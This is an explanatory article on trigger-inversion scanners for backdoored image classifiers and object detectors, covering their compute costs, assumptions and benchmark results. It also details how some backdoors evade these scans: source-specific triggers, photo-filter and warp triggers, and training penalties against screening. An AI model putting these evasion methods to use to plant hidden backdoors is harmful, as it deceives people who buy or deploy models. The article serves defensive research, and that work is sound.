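# Limits of trigger inversion for detecting backdoors in neural networks

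## What a trigger-inversion scan does and what it assumes

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Trigger inversion looks for backdoors in a finished model. Given the model and a set of clean inputs, the scan uses optimisation to reconstruct a possible trigger for each answer the model can give. An unusually small trigger counts as evidence that somebody tampered with the model. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and for triggers with a fixed pattern.

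### A backdoor and the person who has to find it

Suppose an attacker controls the training of a model that recognises traffic signs. The attacker stamps a small white square in the bottom right corner of some training photographs and changes their labels to one class, the target class. After training as usual, the network recognises ordinary signs about as well as one trained on unaltered data, but it assigns nearly every picture with the white square to the target class, whatever sign the picture shows.

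Wang, Yao and colleagues built a backdoored model for *Neural Cleanse*, the 2019 paper that introduced trigger inversion. The model sorted pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and the planted trigger (the pattern that the attacker trains the model to react to) was a square of 4 by 4 pixels. The model assigned 97.4% of trigger-carrying inputs to the target class, a share known as the attack success rate. It classified 96.51% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 96.83% for the same network trained on clean data.

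A difference of a third of a percentage point would not raise suspicion. Two years earlier, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) had shown the same thing with a classifier of US traffic signs. The classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow Post-it note on it, yet its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. The paper considers a user who cannot afford weeks of training on many GPUs and so hires an outside trainer or downloads a pretrained model. This user accepts the model if it reaches a target accuracy on held-out labelled examples. A backdoored model passes that check easily because those examples do not contain the trigger.

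In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) call this situation "full control". The attacker trains the model and can alter the data, labels and training procedure, while the defender can act only after receiving the model. Wang and colleagues assume the defender has the trained network, a set of correctly labelled clean samples and enough computing power to test and modify the network, but not the poisoned training images. The defender needs access to the network itself, not just its outputs, because the search described below uses gradients, which measure how the output changes when the input changes slightly.

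Simpler detection methods do not work well. One is to check whether the model's ordinary mistakes favour one class, on the theory that a backdoor slightly affects normal behaviour. Wang and colleagues report that this consistently failed to expose the backdoor in their traffic-sign model. Another is to look for triggers in incoming images, which is hard because a trigger can take any shape and the defender has never seen it.

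### Searching for a trigger, one class at a time

The method starts from the observation that a backdoor is a shortcut. Suppose someone wants to alter photographs of all 43 kinds of sign so that an honest classifier reads every one of them as a no-entry sign, and wants to use the same alteration each time. The alteration has to be large, since it must cover up whatever each photograph showed before and put in enough of a no-entry sign to settle the answer. In a backdoored model whose target class is no-entry, sixteen white pixels will do it. Wang and colleagues put this as a pair of inequalities:

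δ(any → t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(any → i), for every uninfected class i

Here δ(any → t) is the smallest change that moves inputs of any class into the target class t, and |T| is the size of the planted trigger. The first quantity cannot exceed the second, almost by definition, because the planted trigger is itself a change that moves any input into t. The method also assumes that the planted trigger is much smaller (≪) than the changes that lead into the other classes. There is no proof of this. It rests on the expectations that attackers will keep their triggers small to stay unnoticed and that the classes of a clean network lie far apart.

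To measure δ, the defender needs a general description of what inserting a trigger means. Wang and colleagues use a blending equation:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The formula x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ applies at every pixel and in every colour channel. Here x is the clean image and x′ is the same image with the trigger added. The pattern Δ is an array of colours with the same dimensions as the image. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much the pattern replaces the original there. If a pixel has brightness 100 and the pattern has 255, a mask value of 0 leaves the pixel at 100, a value of 1 sets it to 255, and a value of 0.2 gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131. Earlier attacks used only the values 0 and 1. The scan also allows values in between because its search moves in small steps and so needs a mask that can change slightly.

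The mask m and pattern Δ do not depend on the image x, so the same pair has to work on every image. This distinguishes a trigger from the usual kind of adversarial example, which is tailored to a single image.

The defender now picks a class t, treats it as a possible target class, and looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. The function f is the model, which returns a probability for each class. The first term, ℓ, is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class t. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%, so a low value means that the altered images land in class t. The second term contains the L1 norm of the mask, |m|, which is simply the sum of its values, as none of them is negative. This sum is the trigger size. A solid square of 4 by 4 pixels has size 16,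 and so has a patch of 32 pixels at half strength, which is why the trigger size is only roughly the number of pixels that the trigger overwrites.

The procedure is ordinary training turned around. In training, the images stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the weights of the network. In the scan, the weights stay fixed while the optimiser adjusts m and Δ, each time a little in the direction that lowers the total. (Wang and colleagues use Adam, a standard variety of gradient descent.)

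The weight λ sets how strongly the search penalizes trigger size. A larger mask makes it easier to push images into class t, but it also raises the second term. The search returns an unnecessarily large trigger if λ is too low and one too small to work if λ is too high. Trigger sizes are also hard to compare when one trigger works on every image and another on only half of them. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class t. They raise λ to shrink the mask while the success rate stays above that level, and lower it to let the mask grow when the rate drops. They found that detection did not depend much on the exact level.

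The search for class t produces a candidate trigger, a pattern that may or may not correspond to anything an attacker planted. The defender does not know in advance which class is the target, and so repeats the search for every other class. A model with 43 classes requires 43 searches, and for models with thousands of classes the computing time becomes a problem.

A scan can find a candidate trigger for every class that a model can output, whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the only evidence of a backdoor is how the candidates' sizes compare. A candidate always exists because a mask set to 1 everywhere, combined with a pattern that the model already puts in the target class, replaces every input with that pattern. For the traffic-sign model, this solution has size 1,024, the number of pixels in the image, and any decent search will find a smaller one.

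### Comparing the sizes

No fixed size separates suspicious triggers from harmless ones, because trigger size depends on the resolution of the images and on how different the classes look. The scan therefore compares each class with the other classes of the same model. Wang and colleagues take the median of all trigger sizes and measure each class's distance from it. The median of those distances is called the median absolute deviation. The anomaly index of a class is its own distance divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. The scan flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median, since an unusually large trigger is no sign of a backdoor.

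The constant 1.4826 converts the median absolute deviation into a standard deviation for data that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. An index of 2 then means two standard deviations from the centre. Wang and colleagues read this as a probability above 95% that the class is an outlier. Strictly, it means that about 5% of normally distributed values lie at least that far out, roughly half of them on the small side. Trigger sizes do not follow a bell curve exactly, since they cannot fall below zero and spread unevenly around their centre. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and cite statistical research in which the measure also works for asymmetric data.

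Consider a model with ten classes whose candidate triggers have these (invented) sizes:

| Trigger size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66 | 3.56 |
| 62 | 20 | 1.08 |
| 70 | 12 | 0.65 |
| 75 | 7 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 84 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 88 | 6 | 0.32 |
| 95 | 13 | 0.70 |
| 101 | 19 | 1.03 |
| 110 | 28 | 1.51 |

The median is 82, halfway between 80 and 84. The distances from it, in order, are 2, 2, 6, 7, 12, 13, 19, 20, 28 and 66. Their median is 12.5, which multiplied by 1.4826 gives 18.53. The class with the trigger of size 16 is 66 below the median, and 66 divided by 18.53 is 3.56, well above the threshold. The next largest distance, 28, gives 1.51, which is below the threshold. In this model the scan would flag any single class whose trigger was smaller than about 45, if the median and spread stayed the same.

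Using the mean and standard deviation instead would have given a weaker signal. The ten sizes have a mean of 78.1 and a standard deviation of about 26, so the class at 16 lies only 2.4 standard deviations below the mean. The outlier is harder to detect this way because it inflates the standard deviation. One or even several extreme values barely change the median, so medians are a sensible choice when the number of backdoors is unknown.

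### The first results

Wang and colleagues tried the scan on six infected models. They had planted backdoors in four of them using the BadNets recipe: a recogniser of handwritten digits with 10 classes, the traffic-sign model with 43, and two face recognisers with 65 and 1,283. In each, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the picture, and 10 to 20% of the training data was poisoned. The other two models came from the inventors of the Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons strongly instead of using an arbitrary pattern. Both recognised 2,622 faces, and their triggers covered 7% of the picture.

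All six infected models scored above 3 on the anomaly index, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. A model's score is the index of the class with its smallest candidate trigger. In every infected model, the trigger for the target class was also much smaller than the smallest trigger for any uninfected class. This was an excellent result for a first test, but the test was small. The two Trojan Attack models were the same network before infection, so there were only five distinct clean models, and eleven networks are too few to establish an error rate. The same paper also reports that the outlier test fails in some cases with very large triggers or many infected classes.

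The search in these experiments used the training images, which a buyer of a finished model may not have. An appendix therefore repeats the detection runs with half of the test images, and the infected models again scored above 3 and the clean ones below 2. That half came to 5,000 images for the digit model and over 30,000 for the larger of the two face recognisers that the authors had infected themselves. For the smaller one it was only 325, or five per person, which is closer to what a defender with few clean inputs would have.

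The scan was less accurate at identifying the target class than at deciding whether a model was infected. In four of the six infected models it flagged only the target class. In the face recogniser with 1,283 classes it also flagged 23 uninfected classes, and in one of the Trojan Attack models it also flagged one. The 23 are less alarming than they sound because they make up just under 2% of the uninfected classes, about the share of a normal distribution that lies more than two standard deviations below the mean. Wang and colleagues did not regard the false flags as a practical problem. They argued that a class that inputs can easily be forced into deserves a warning anyway, and that retraining the model to ignore the extra triggers reduced accuracy by less than 1%. That is a fair reply for someone who wants to repair the model, but it is less helpful for working out what the attacker was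 after.

Trigger inversion has since grown into a family of methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report on a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, calls it "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger. The report describes three variants. Input-based methods, which would include Neural Cleanse, alter clean inputs until the output changes. Neuron-based methods find neurons that can switch the output to another class, then construct an input that activates them. Representation-based methods search for regularities in the network's internal activations. The main alternative to trigger inversion, statistical analysis of the weights, is much faster and needs no inputs, but it yields only a probability that a model has a backdoor, whereas trigger inversion produces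 a pattern that the defender can inspect and test.

### The assumptions

No detector of this kind works without assumptions. NIST cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data, unless one assumes something more about the attack. In its original form, Neural Cleanse relies on seven assumptions, some of which Wang and colleagues state openly while others are built into the equations:

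- The planted trigger is small, because the attacker does not want anyone to notice it.
- The planted trigger is fixed, with the same pattern at the same place in every input.
- A mask and a pattern can express the trigger, so that inserting it means overwriting some pixels, wholly or partly, and leaving the rest alone.
- The trigger works on inputs of any class, so that a search over a mixture of clean images can find it.
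- The attacker has infected only a few of the classes, so that the median describes the uninfected ones.
- If there is a planted trigger, the optimiser finds it, or finds something at least as small that has the same effect.
- A candidate trigger far smaller than those of the other classes is the result of tampering, and an honestly trained model does not produce one.

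## The cost of one search per class

Because a scan runs one search per class, a full scan of a face recogniser with thousands of classes can take days or weeks. A defender who cannot wait that long has to stop some searches early or skip them. Doing so relies on a guess about which classes are harmless, and if the guess is wrong, the scan misses the backdoor.

### Where the time goes

The cost of a scan is roughly a product of four factors:

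searches × steps per search × clean images per step × one forward and backward pass

At each step, the optimiser adds the current candidate trigger to a batch of images and runs them through the network (the forward pass). It then works back through the layers to compute how each value in the mask and pattern affected the result (the backward pass). The backward pass must go through every layer because the trigger is in the input.

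Wang and colleagues timed the scan on their face recogniser with 1,283 classes. Each search took 14.6 seconds on average on one Nvidia Titan X graphics card, so the whole scan took 5.2 hours. They estimated that a full scan would take up to 17 days for more complicated models, such as the two Trojan Attack face recognisers with 2,622 classes. That is almost 80 times as long for about twice as many classes, so most of the increase must come from the time per search, which rises to more than nine minutes. The Trojan Attack models have 16 layers instead of 8, and their pictures have about 19 times as many pixels.

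The searches are independent, so a defender with ten graphics cards could finish in about a tenth of the time, though the total computation would be the same.

Whether a slow scan is acceptable depends on who is scanning. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that a scan is a one-time effort, and someone who buys a single model for a critical purpose might reasonably wait 17 days, but that is too long for someone who has to check hundreds of downloaded models. The competitions of TrojAI, the IARPA research programme on backdoors, required scanners to check many models quickly. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a scanner had 24 hours for 100 test models in the first round, or about 14 minutes per model, and ten minutes per model in the next three rounds. Neural Cleanse exceeded the time limit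 in all four rounds.

### Backdoors that work on only one class of input

The figures so far assume a trigger that works on inputs of any class. An attacker can also train a source-specific backdoor, which reacts to the trigger only when the input belongs to one chosen class, the source class. A sticker might then make the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs but have no effect on other signs. Wang and colleagues, who call such backdoors "partial", note that an attacker might choose one to escape detection.

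The basic search is likely to miss a backdoor of this kind. It looks for one mask and pattern that send more than 99% of a mixed set of images into the target class. If the set contains equal numbers of 43 kinds of traffic sign, the planted trigger works on only one image in 43. The mask must also move the other 42 kinds, for which the model has no shortcut. It therefore ends up about as large as it would be in a clean model, and the target class no longer stands out from the other classes.

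Wang and colleagues therefore propose a variant that runs a separate search for every pair of classes. For a source class s and a target class t, the optimiser uses only images of class s and searches for the smallest trigger that sends them into t. The outlier test then compares trigger sizes across pairs instead of across classes. The variant also covers a backdoor with several source classes, since the trigger works on each of them individually.

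Each ordered pair of classes needs its own search, because a shortcut from s to t does not lead from t to s. A model with N classes therefore needs N × (N − 1) searches, and the scan time grows with the square of the number of classes. The scan takes 90 searches for ten digits and 1,806 for 43 traffic signs. The face recogniser with 1,283 classes needs 1,644,806 searches, which would take about 278 days at 14.6 seconds each.

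Nobody ran that scan, so the 278 days are only an illustration. The calculation assumes that searching one pair takes as long as an ordinary search. Searching one pair uses fewer images, which makes each step faster if the source class has too few to fill a batch. But the optimiser still has to take its steps, so the time saved is probably smaller than the drop in the number of images suggests.

There is little evidence that the pairwise variant works. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor for one pair of classes in their digit recogniser, which took the least computation to scan of all their models, and found it. They say a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra factor from N to log N, but they leave the evaluation to future work and do not explain how to divide the classes. The obvious way would be to search over half of the source classes at once, keep whichever half yields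 the smaller trigger, and split that half again. This may not work, because the half containing the true source class also contains many classes that the planted trigger does not affect. The search has to find a trigger that moves inputs from all of those classes to the target as well, so the first few splits may give little indication of which half to keep.

Searching pairs also produces more false alarms. If the trigger sizes of the 1.6 million face pairs followed a normal distribution, the usual threshold would flag about 37,000 of them in a model without any backdoor.

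Later measurements confirm that the number of class pairs makes the scan too slow to be practical. Shen and colleagues could not finish a Neural Cleanse scan of a TrojAI model with 23 classes, which has 506 pairs, within 15 hours. On models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a scan for ordinary backdoors took about 61 hours per model. They report that Neural Cleanse could not finish the scan for source-specific backdoors, and give the time as two weeks for one model.

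### Stopping most searches early

Wang and colleagues, who invented the method, also proposed the first way to reduce its computation. They noticed that the optimiser finds an approximate trigger within a few iterations, and that the remaining iterations only refine it. The trigger's approximate size may be enough to tell which classes are suspicious.

The faster scheme starts the search for every class and ranks the classes by trigger size after each iteration. On the face recogniser with 1,283 classes, after ten iterations, about 80 of the 100 classes with the smallest triggers stayed the same from one iteration to the next. Once more than 50 of the 100 have stayed the same for ten iterations in a row, the scheme stops searching every class and runs the full search for only 200, made up of the top 100 in the ranking and a random sample of 100. The outlier test requires an estimate of ordinary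 trigger size, which has to come from the random sample because the top-ranked classes have unusually small triggers.

The first stage took 35 minutes and the second 44, so the scan took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2. It still flagged the target class, with an anomaly index of 3.92 compared with 3.91 for the full scan, and flagged 9 uninfected classes instead of 23. Wang and colleagues also used the scheme on the face recognisers with 2,622 classes, where a full scan would have needed the most computation.

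The scheme fails if the target class is not near the top when the ranking stops. In the face recogniser, the rank of the target class settled after about 12 iterations, close to the earliest point at which the scheme could have stopped. A list of 100 classes left plenty of room for error there, but a list of five leaves much less. Shen and colleagues describe a TrojAI model with 14 classes and an ordinary backdoor, for which the time limit allowed only five full searches. After ten steps, the trigger for the target class was still larger than most of the others, so the scan dropped the target class.

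Early selection also did little better than guessing on the training models of the first four TrojAI rounds, where it classified 58% of models correctly on average and about half of the models had backdoors. Shen and colleagues kept three of five classes in the first round and a fifth of the classes or pairs in the others. This was a stricter cut than in the original scheme, which kept 100 classes and tested whether the ranking was stable. But a longer list evidently did not solve the problem. When Shen and colleagues kept 100 classes on the ImageNet models, as Wang and colleagues had done, accuracy was 64% for ordinary backdoors and 54% for source-specific ones.

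Solving this by running every search longer before choosing a class would also take a lot of computation. Shen and colleagues tracked how the target class ranked in 400 backdoored models, 100 from each of four sets. After two rounds of optimisation, the target class had the smallest trigger in only 60 to 70% of the models. The share eventually rose to about 90%, but the number of rounds this took varied between the sets, and running 20 rounds for every class takes hundreds of passes through the images.

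### Returning to the classes that looked unpromising

Shen and colleagues' own scanner, K-Arm, avoids making a final choice early by treating the allocation of computing time as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to play the best one, but can only identify it by spending coins on the others. In K-Arm, each class is an arm, and so is each ordered pair of classes if the scan covers source-specific backdoors. A model with 23 classes then has 23 + 506 = 529 arms.

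The scanner plays one arm at a time. A play consists of optimising the trigger until it becomes smaller than before while still sending more than 99% of the images into the target class, or giving up after ten passes through the images. Every arm gets two plays to begin with. After that, the scanner picks an arm at random with probability 0.3, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest score:

score = (first size − current size) / time spent + 100,000 / current size

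(The formula in the paper has the two sizes in the opposite order, which would give higher scores to the arms that made the least progress, but the intended order is clear from the text.) The first term measures how fast the trigger has been shrinking, and the second is higher for triggers that are already small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trigger for one class has shrunk from 1,200 to 1,000 in 20 seconds. Its score is 10 + 100 = 110. The trigger for another class has shrunk from 4,000 to 2,000 in the same time, so its score is 100 + 50 = 150. The scanner continues with the second class, which early selection by size would have dropped because its trigger is still twice as large.

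The reasoning behind the first term is that the trigger for an untargeted class may shrink quickly at first but then stops shrinking, while the trigger for a target class can shrink much further. When the other searches stall, the scanner switches to the target class. The random choices allow the scanner to return to a class whose search started badly.

K-Arm leaves most searches unfinished, so their trigger sizes are a poor guide to the size expected for an ordinary class. It therefore compares the smallest trigger with a fixed threshold, 300 for the TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet, instead of using the anomaly index. This loses an advantage of the original method, which derives its standard from the model being examined. A defender with an unfamiliar kind of model would first have to find a suitable threshold.

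When there are hundreds of thousands of pairs, the two opening plays of each arm account for the largest share of the computation. K-Arm can therefore screen the arms beforehand by running clean images through the model, without any optimisation. The attacker trained the model on pictures of many classes that carried the trigger and were labelled as the target class, so the model also slightly associates the ordinary contents of those pictures with the target class. It therefore tends to give the target class a fairly high score even on clean images. The screening keeps a class if its score ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images. It keeps a pair if the target class ranks in the top quarter for at least 90% of the source class's images. On ImageNet, this reduced 1,000 classes to 20.

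Shen and colleagues ran the scanners on the same machine. Their results show the average time per model, with the share of models classified correctly where they report it for the TrojAI rounds:

| Scanner | TrojAI round 1 (five classes) | TrojAI round 2 (more classes, and pairs) | ImageNet, ordinary backdoors (time only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 624 s, 72% | over 30,000 s | 221,000 s |
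| Neural Cleanse with early selection | 508 s, 71% | 3,708 s, 51% | 43,000 s |
| K-Arm | 276 s, 90% | 1,957 s, 76% | 19,000 s |
| K-Arm with screening | – | 141 s, 75% | 224 s |
| K-Arm with screening, pairs in both directions | – | 341 s, 89% | – |

The version in the last row searches a promising pair of classes in both directions, because a small trigger should work both ways if the classes merely look alike, but only one way if there is a backdoor. This version takes about twice as long as K-Arm with screening alone but is much more accurate in round 2.

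Reese and colleagues put K-Arm's saving at 62 to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, which they say invert triggers for every class. Shen and colleagues instead say that ABS selects suspicious neurons first, so it doesn't have to go through the classes. The saving depends on how many searches K-Arm can avoid. In the first round, which had five classes, K-Arm took only 56% less time than Neural Cleanse. In the second round, the saving exceeded 93% even without screening.

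Surprisingly, K-Arm was also more accurate than the exhaustive search in the first round, where Neural Cleanse had time to finish. Shen and colleagues argue that an exhaustive search spends so long optimising on classes without a backdoor that it finds small triggers there too, which cause false alarms. Some of the difference may also come from K-Arm's use of a threshold suited to the TrojAI models instead of an outlier test.

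An attacker who knows about the screening can try to defeat it. Shen and colleagues tested this on models for CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, by adding a training penalty that lowered the target class's scores on clean images. Without the penalty, K-Arm detected all the backdoors. With a strong penalty, it detected 40%, but the model's accuracy on clean images fell from 80% to 65.5%, which a buyer would notice. An even stronger penalty destroyed the backdoor. The result is reassuring about this attack, though it rests on ten models. Shen and colleagues did not know how to design an attack against K-Arm's scheduling itself and left that question open.

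### Doing without the loop over classes

Another way to reduce computation is to run one search for all target classes instead of one per class. The Scalable Trojan Scanner (Harikumar et al., 2020) looks for a small change to the input that makes the model give the same answer for different images, whatever that answer is. The method assumes that the trigger works on inputs from every class, since a source-specific trigger does not make the model give the same answer across classes.

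*Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also searches without choosing a target class in advance. Its first stage, called Steps, pushes an image away from its original class, rather than toward a target, and records the class in which it ends up. In a backdoored model, images should reach the target class sooner and more often than other classes. For each original class, the method divides the destinations into two clusters and treats the class that stands out as a possible target. This identifies suspicious pairs of original and target classes without a separate search for each pair.

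A second stage reconstructs the trigger more precisely. It compares how the suspect model and a clean model react to small disturbances at different places in the image, and restricts the search to the places where the trigger probably is. The defender has to train the clean model, which takes further time and data. Sun and colleagues compared both stages with Neural Cleanse and two other inversion methods, GangSweep, which trains a network to generate triggers, and MESA, which estimates a whole distribution of possible triggers. The times are in seconds per sample on the authors' computer, which had an Nvidia RTX 3060 graphics card:

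| Task | Classes | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse | MESA | Steps | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 1.36 | 2.32 | 15.91 | 0.14 | 2.51 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 12.04 | 74.84 | 430.24 | 0.27 | 22.12 |
| Faces | 83 | 57.33 | 249.69 | 3,320.87 | 0.53 | 541.26 |

These times are per sample, so they cannot be compared with the times per model given by Wang and colleagues or Shen and colleagues. In the table, the advantage of Steps grows with the number of classes, as expected of a method that does not loop over them. Steps is about 17 times as fast as Neural Cleanse on digits and about 470 times as fast on faces. Sun and colleagues predict a speed-up equal to the number of classes, which would be 10 for digits and 83 for faces. The measured speed-ups are well above that, so part of the difference must come from something other than the missing loop, perhaps the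 number of iterations or the way Sun and colleagues implemented Neural Cleanse.

The second stage is slower than Neural Cleanse on digits and more than twice as slow on faces. Sun and colleagues reply that it only has to process the samples that Steps has flagged. But the scan then depends again on a quick first selection, which can err when an image moves to a similar-looking class instead of the attacker's target. In their own tests on traffic signs with a BadNets trigger, Steps found 83% of the infected classes and Neural Cleanse 70%. Adding the second stage raised the figure for Steps to 98%, so the method needs its slow stage to reach a convincing detection rate.

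Universal Litmus Patterns, a method that Kolouri and colleagues published in 2020, avoids inversion. They used a large collection of clean and backdoored models to learn a small set of input patterns to which the two kinds respond differently, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their responses. To check a new model, a defender only has to feed it the patterns and pass its outputs to the classifier. On the test set of the first TrojAI round, Shen and colleagues measured 0.1 seconds per model for this method and 290 seconds for K-Arm.

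The speed did not help much, because the results were poor. Shen and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.59 for the litmus patterns and 0.91 for K-Arm. The ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They had trained the patterns on 500 models from the same round and suspect that the classifier overfitted, because the triggers in those models had few features in common. The classes also varied between the TrojAI models, unlike in the original work. Shen and colleagues did not run the method in later rounds because it could not handle the different network structures. They were testing a competing method under conditions that did not suit it, and it may do better where all models share one structure and one list of classes. Even then, somebody first has to obtain hundreds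 of models already labelled as clean or backdoored. The method moves work from scanning to preparation, which is worthwhile only for a defender with many similar models to check.

### Object detectors

Other factors can matter more than the number of classes. An object detector draws a rectangular box around each object in a picture and labels it. According to Cheng and colleagues, a trigger can make the detector mislabel an object, miss it, report an object that isn't there, or put a box in the wrong place.

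A search for such a backdoor has to consider the target class, the trigger's position and the box that the trigger affects. A picture of 300 by 300 pixels has about two billion possible boxes. With B boxes and N classes, there are N × B × B combinations, not counting the trigger's shape and colours. In TrojAI's tenth round, on object detection, entrants had ten minutes per model. Cheng and colleagues report that existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took 50 hours on average, 300 times the limit.

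Their own scanner, ODSCAN, removes these factors one after another, starting with the trigger's position. A trigger far from an object can hardly affect it consistently across many scenes, so the scanner tries only positions on or near the object. Cheng and colleagues argue that an attacker could get around this only by poisoning the model so heavily that a simple check of its behaviour would expose the backdoor.

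The second reduction uses the detector's own candidate boxes. A common type of detector called SSD produces 8,732 candidates for every picture of this size, then discards those with low confidence and those that duplicate a better one, leaving about eight on average. Cheng and colleagues drew 100 random boxes on a picture and found that most roughly matched one of the built-in candidates, with an overlap of more than half of the area that the two boxes covered together. The scanner can therefore work with 8,732 boxes instead of two billion. It runs its optimisation on the candidates before the model discards any, because gradients cannot pass through the discarding step.

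Viewed this way, a backdoor that shifts a box also works by changing labels. The model reclassifies the original box as background, which hides it, and reclassifies a nearby background box as the object. A search for changed labels can therefore find shifted boxes too.

Running a separate search for each of the 8,732 boxes would still take a lot of computation. ODSCAN first pushes all the boxes under consideration towards the target class at once, for only a few steps. In a backdoored model, some boxes respond more strongly than the rest, and the scanner concentrates on those, revising its selection as it goes. This leaves one search per target class for each object in the picture, so the amount of computation is again proportional to N.

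The last way to reduce the work is to search fewer classes. Before any optimisation, ODSCAN stamps random patches on or near the objects and measures how much the model's scores for the other classes rise. By default it keeps the five pairs of original and target class with the highest scores. In a backdoored model, a small trigger is enough to turn the original class into the target class, so even a random patch may raise the target's score. Cheng and colleagues use these scores only to decide where to search, not as evidence of a backdoor, because random patches can disturb a clean model as well.

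With these reductions, ODSCAN needed 430.8 seconds per model in TrojAI's thirteenth round, the second on object detection, and achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.926, compared with 0.763 for the runner-up. Here the faster method was also the better detector, as K-Arm had been for image classifiers. But ODSCAN never searches for the trigger if the attacker's pair of classes is not among the five pairs selected using random patches. Its rule about position is also based on how known attacks behave, so the search would not cover a backdoor whose trigger works reliably from the far side of the picture.

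## Triggers that are not small patches

Faster scans still look for one mask m and one pattern Δ that overwrite a small part of the image, following the equation x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ. Attackers don't have to choose a trigger that fits this equation. Some published attacks change the whole image slightly, and others change each image differently. An attacker can also use an object that belongs in the scene as the trigger, or plant a backdoor that does nothing until the buyer adapts the model to a new task.

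One research group supplies most of the measurements. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, and Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, tested existing scanners on several kinds of trigger. (Their first author is Zhenting Wang, not the Bolun Wang who led the work on Neural Cleanse.) They compared 20 backdoored models of each kind with 20 clean ones, and gave the scanners ten clean images per class. The table shows how many of the 20 models each scanner flagged:

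| Models | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | ABS | DeepInspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern in the pixels | 19 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Photo filter | 2 | 0 | 13 | 6 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| New pattern for each image (Input-Aware) | – | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Clean models (false alarms) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The Neural Cleanse column comes from the 2023 paper, and the ABS and DeepInspect columns come from the 2022 paper. DeepInspect trains a network to generate candidate triggers. K-Arm appears in both papers with identical figures wherever they overlap, so the second paper probably reuses the first paper's results rather than confirming them independently. Each paper also proposes its own detector, which gives its authors some interest in the older scanners doing badly. But every scanner did well on fixed patterns, so a broken set-up does not explain the low numbers further down.

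### Changes to the whole image

The simplest whole-image trigger is a faint overlay. In the Blend attack, the attacker mixes a fixed picture, such as a cartoon cat, into the whole photograph. The blending equation can express this exactly, with the same low mask value at every pixel, but the mask is no longer small. At a strength of 10% on a 32-by-32-pixel image, its size is 0.1 × 1,024, or about 102, more than six times that of a solid 4-by-4-pixel square.

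Photo filters like those on Instagram do not fit the equation. At any one pixel, blending multiplies the difference between two images by 1 − m, so it can only keep the difference or shrink it. Suppose two images have brightness 100 and 150 at the same pixel, and a filter that raises contrast changes these to 80 and 170. The difference grows from 50 to 90, which no choice of m and Δ can produce. A black-and-white filter also does not fit, because it mixes the three colour channels while the equation treats each one separately.

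The results for filters were correspondingly poor. K-Arm missed all 20 models with filter triggers, Neural Cleanse caught two, and ABS caught 13. ABS may have done better because its inventors also introduced the filter attack and designed the scanner with it in mind.

WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran introduced in 2021, uses a slight warp of the image as its trigger, as if the image were printed on a rubber sheet and pulled at a few points. The warp changes almost every pixel, but people hardly notice it.

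A small calculation shows how this affects the trigger size. It uses a row of pixels from a greyscale image and a warp, much simpler than WaNet's, that shifts everything half a pixel to the right. Each pixel's new brightness is the average of its own old brightness and its left neighbour's. The pixel just to the left of this row has brightness 100.

| Before | After | Change | Smallest mask value |
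|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 110 | −10 | 0.083 |
| 150 | 135 | −15 | 0.100 |
| 140 | 145 | +5 | 0.043 |
| 110 | 125 | +15 | 0.103 |
| 90 | 100 | +10 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 95 | −5 | 0.050 |
| 130 | 115 | −15 | 0.115 |
| 120 | 125 | +5 | 0.037 |

The last column assumes the most favourable pattern, which is white (255) where a pixel must get brighter and black (0) where it must get darker. For example, raising a pixel from 110 to 125 requires a mask value of 15 ÷ (255 − 110) = 0.103.

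All eight pixels change, but none by more than 15 levels out of 255. The mask values average about 0.074, so over a 32-by-32 image with similar texture they would add up to about 76, almost five times the size of the 4-by-4 square. In the invented ten-class example, the scan flagged only classes with triggers smaller than about 45, so it would not flag a target class with a trigger of size 76.

This mask reproduces the warp on only one image. In another image, the left neighbour of a given pixel may be brighter instead of darker, so the pixel has to change in the opposite direction. But a fixed pattern can only pull the pixel towards one value, whatever its neighbours look like. No single mask and pattern, however large, can therefore reproduce the warp on every image.

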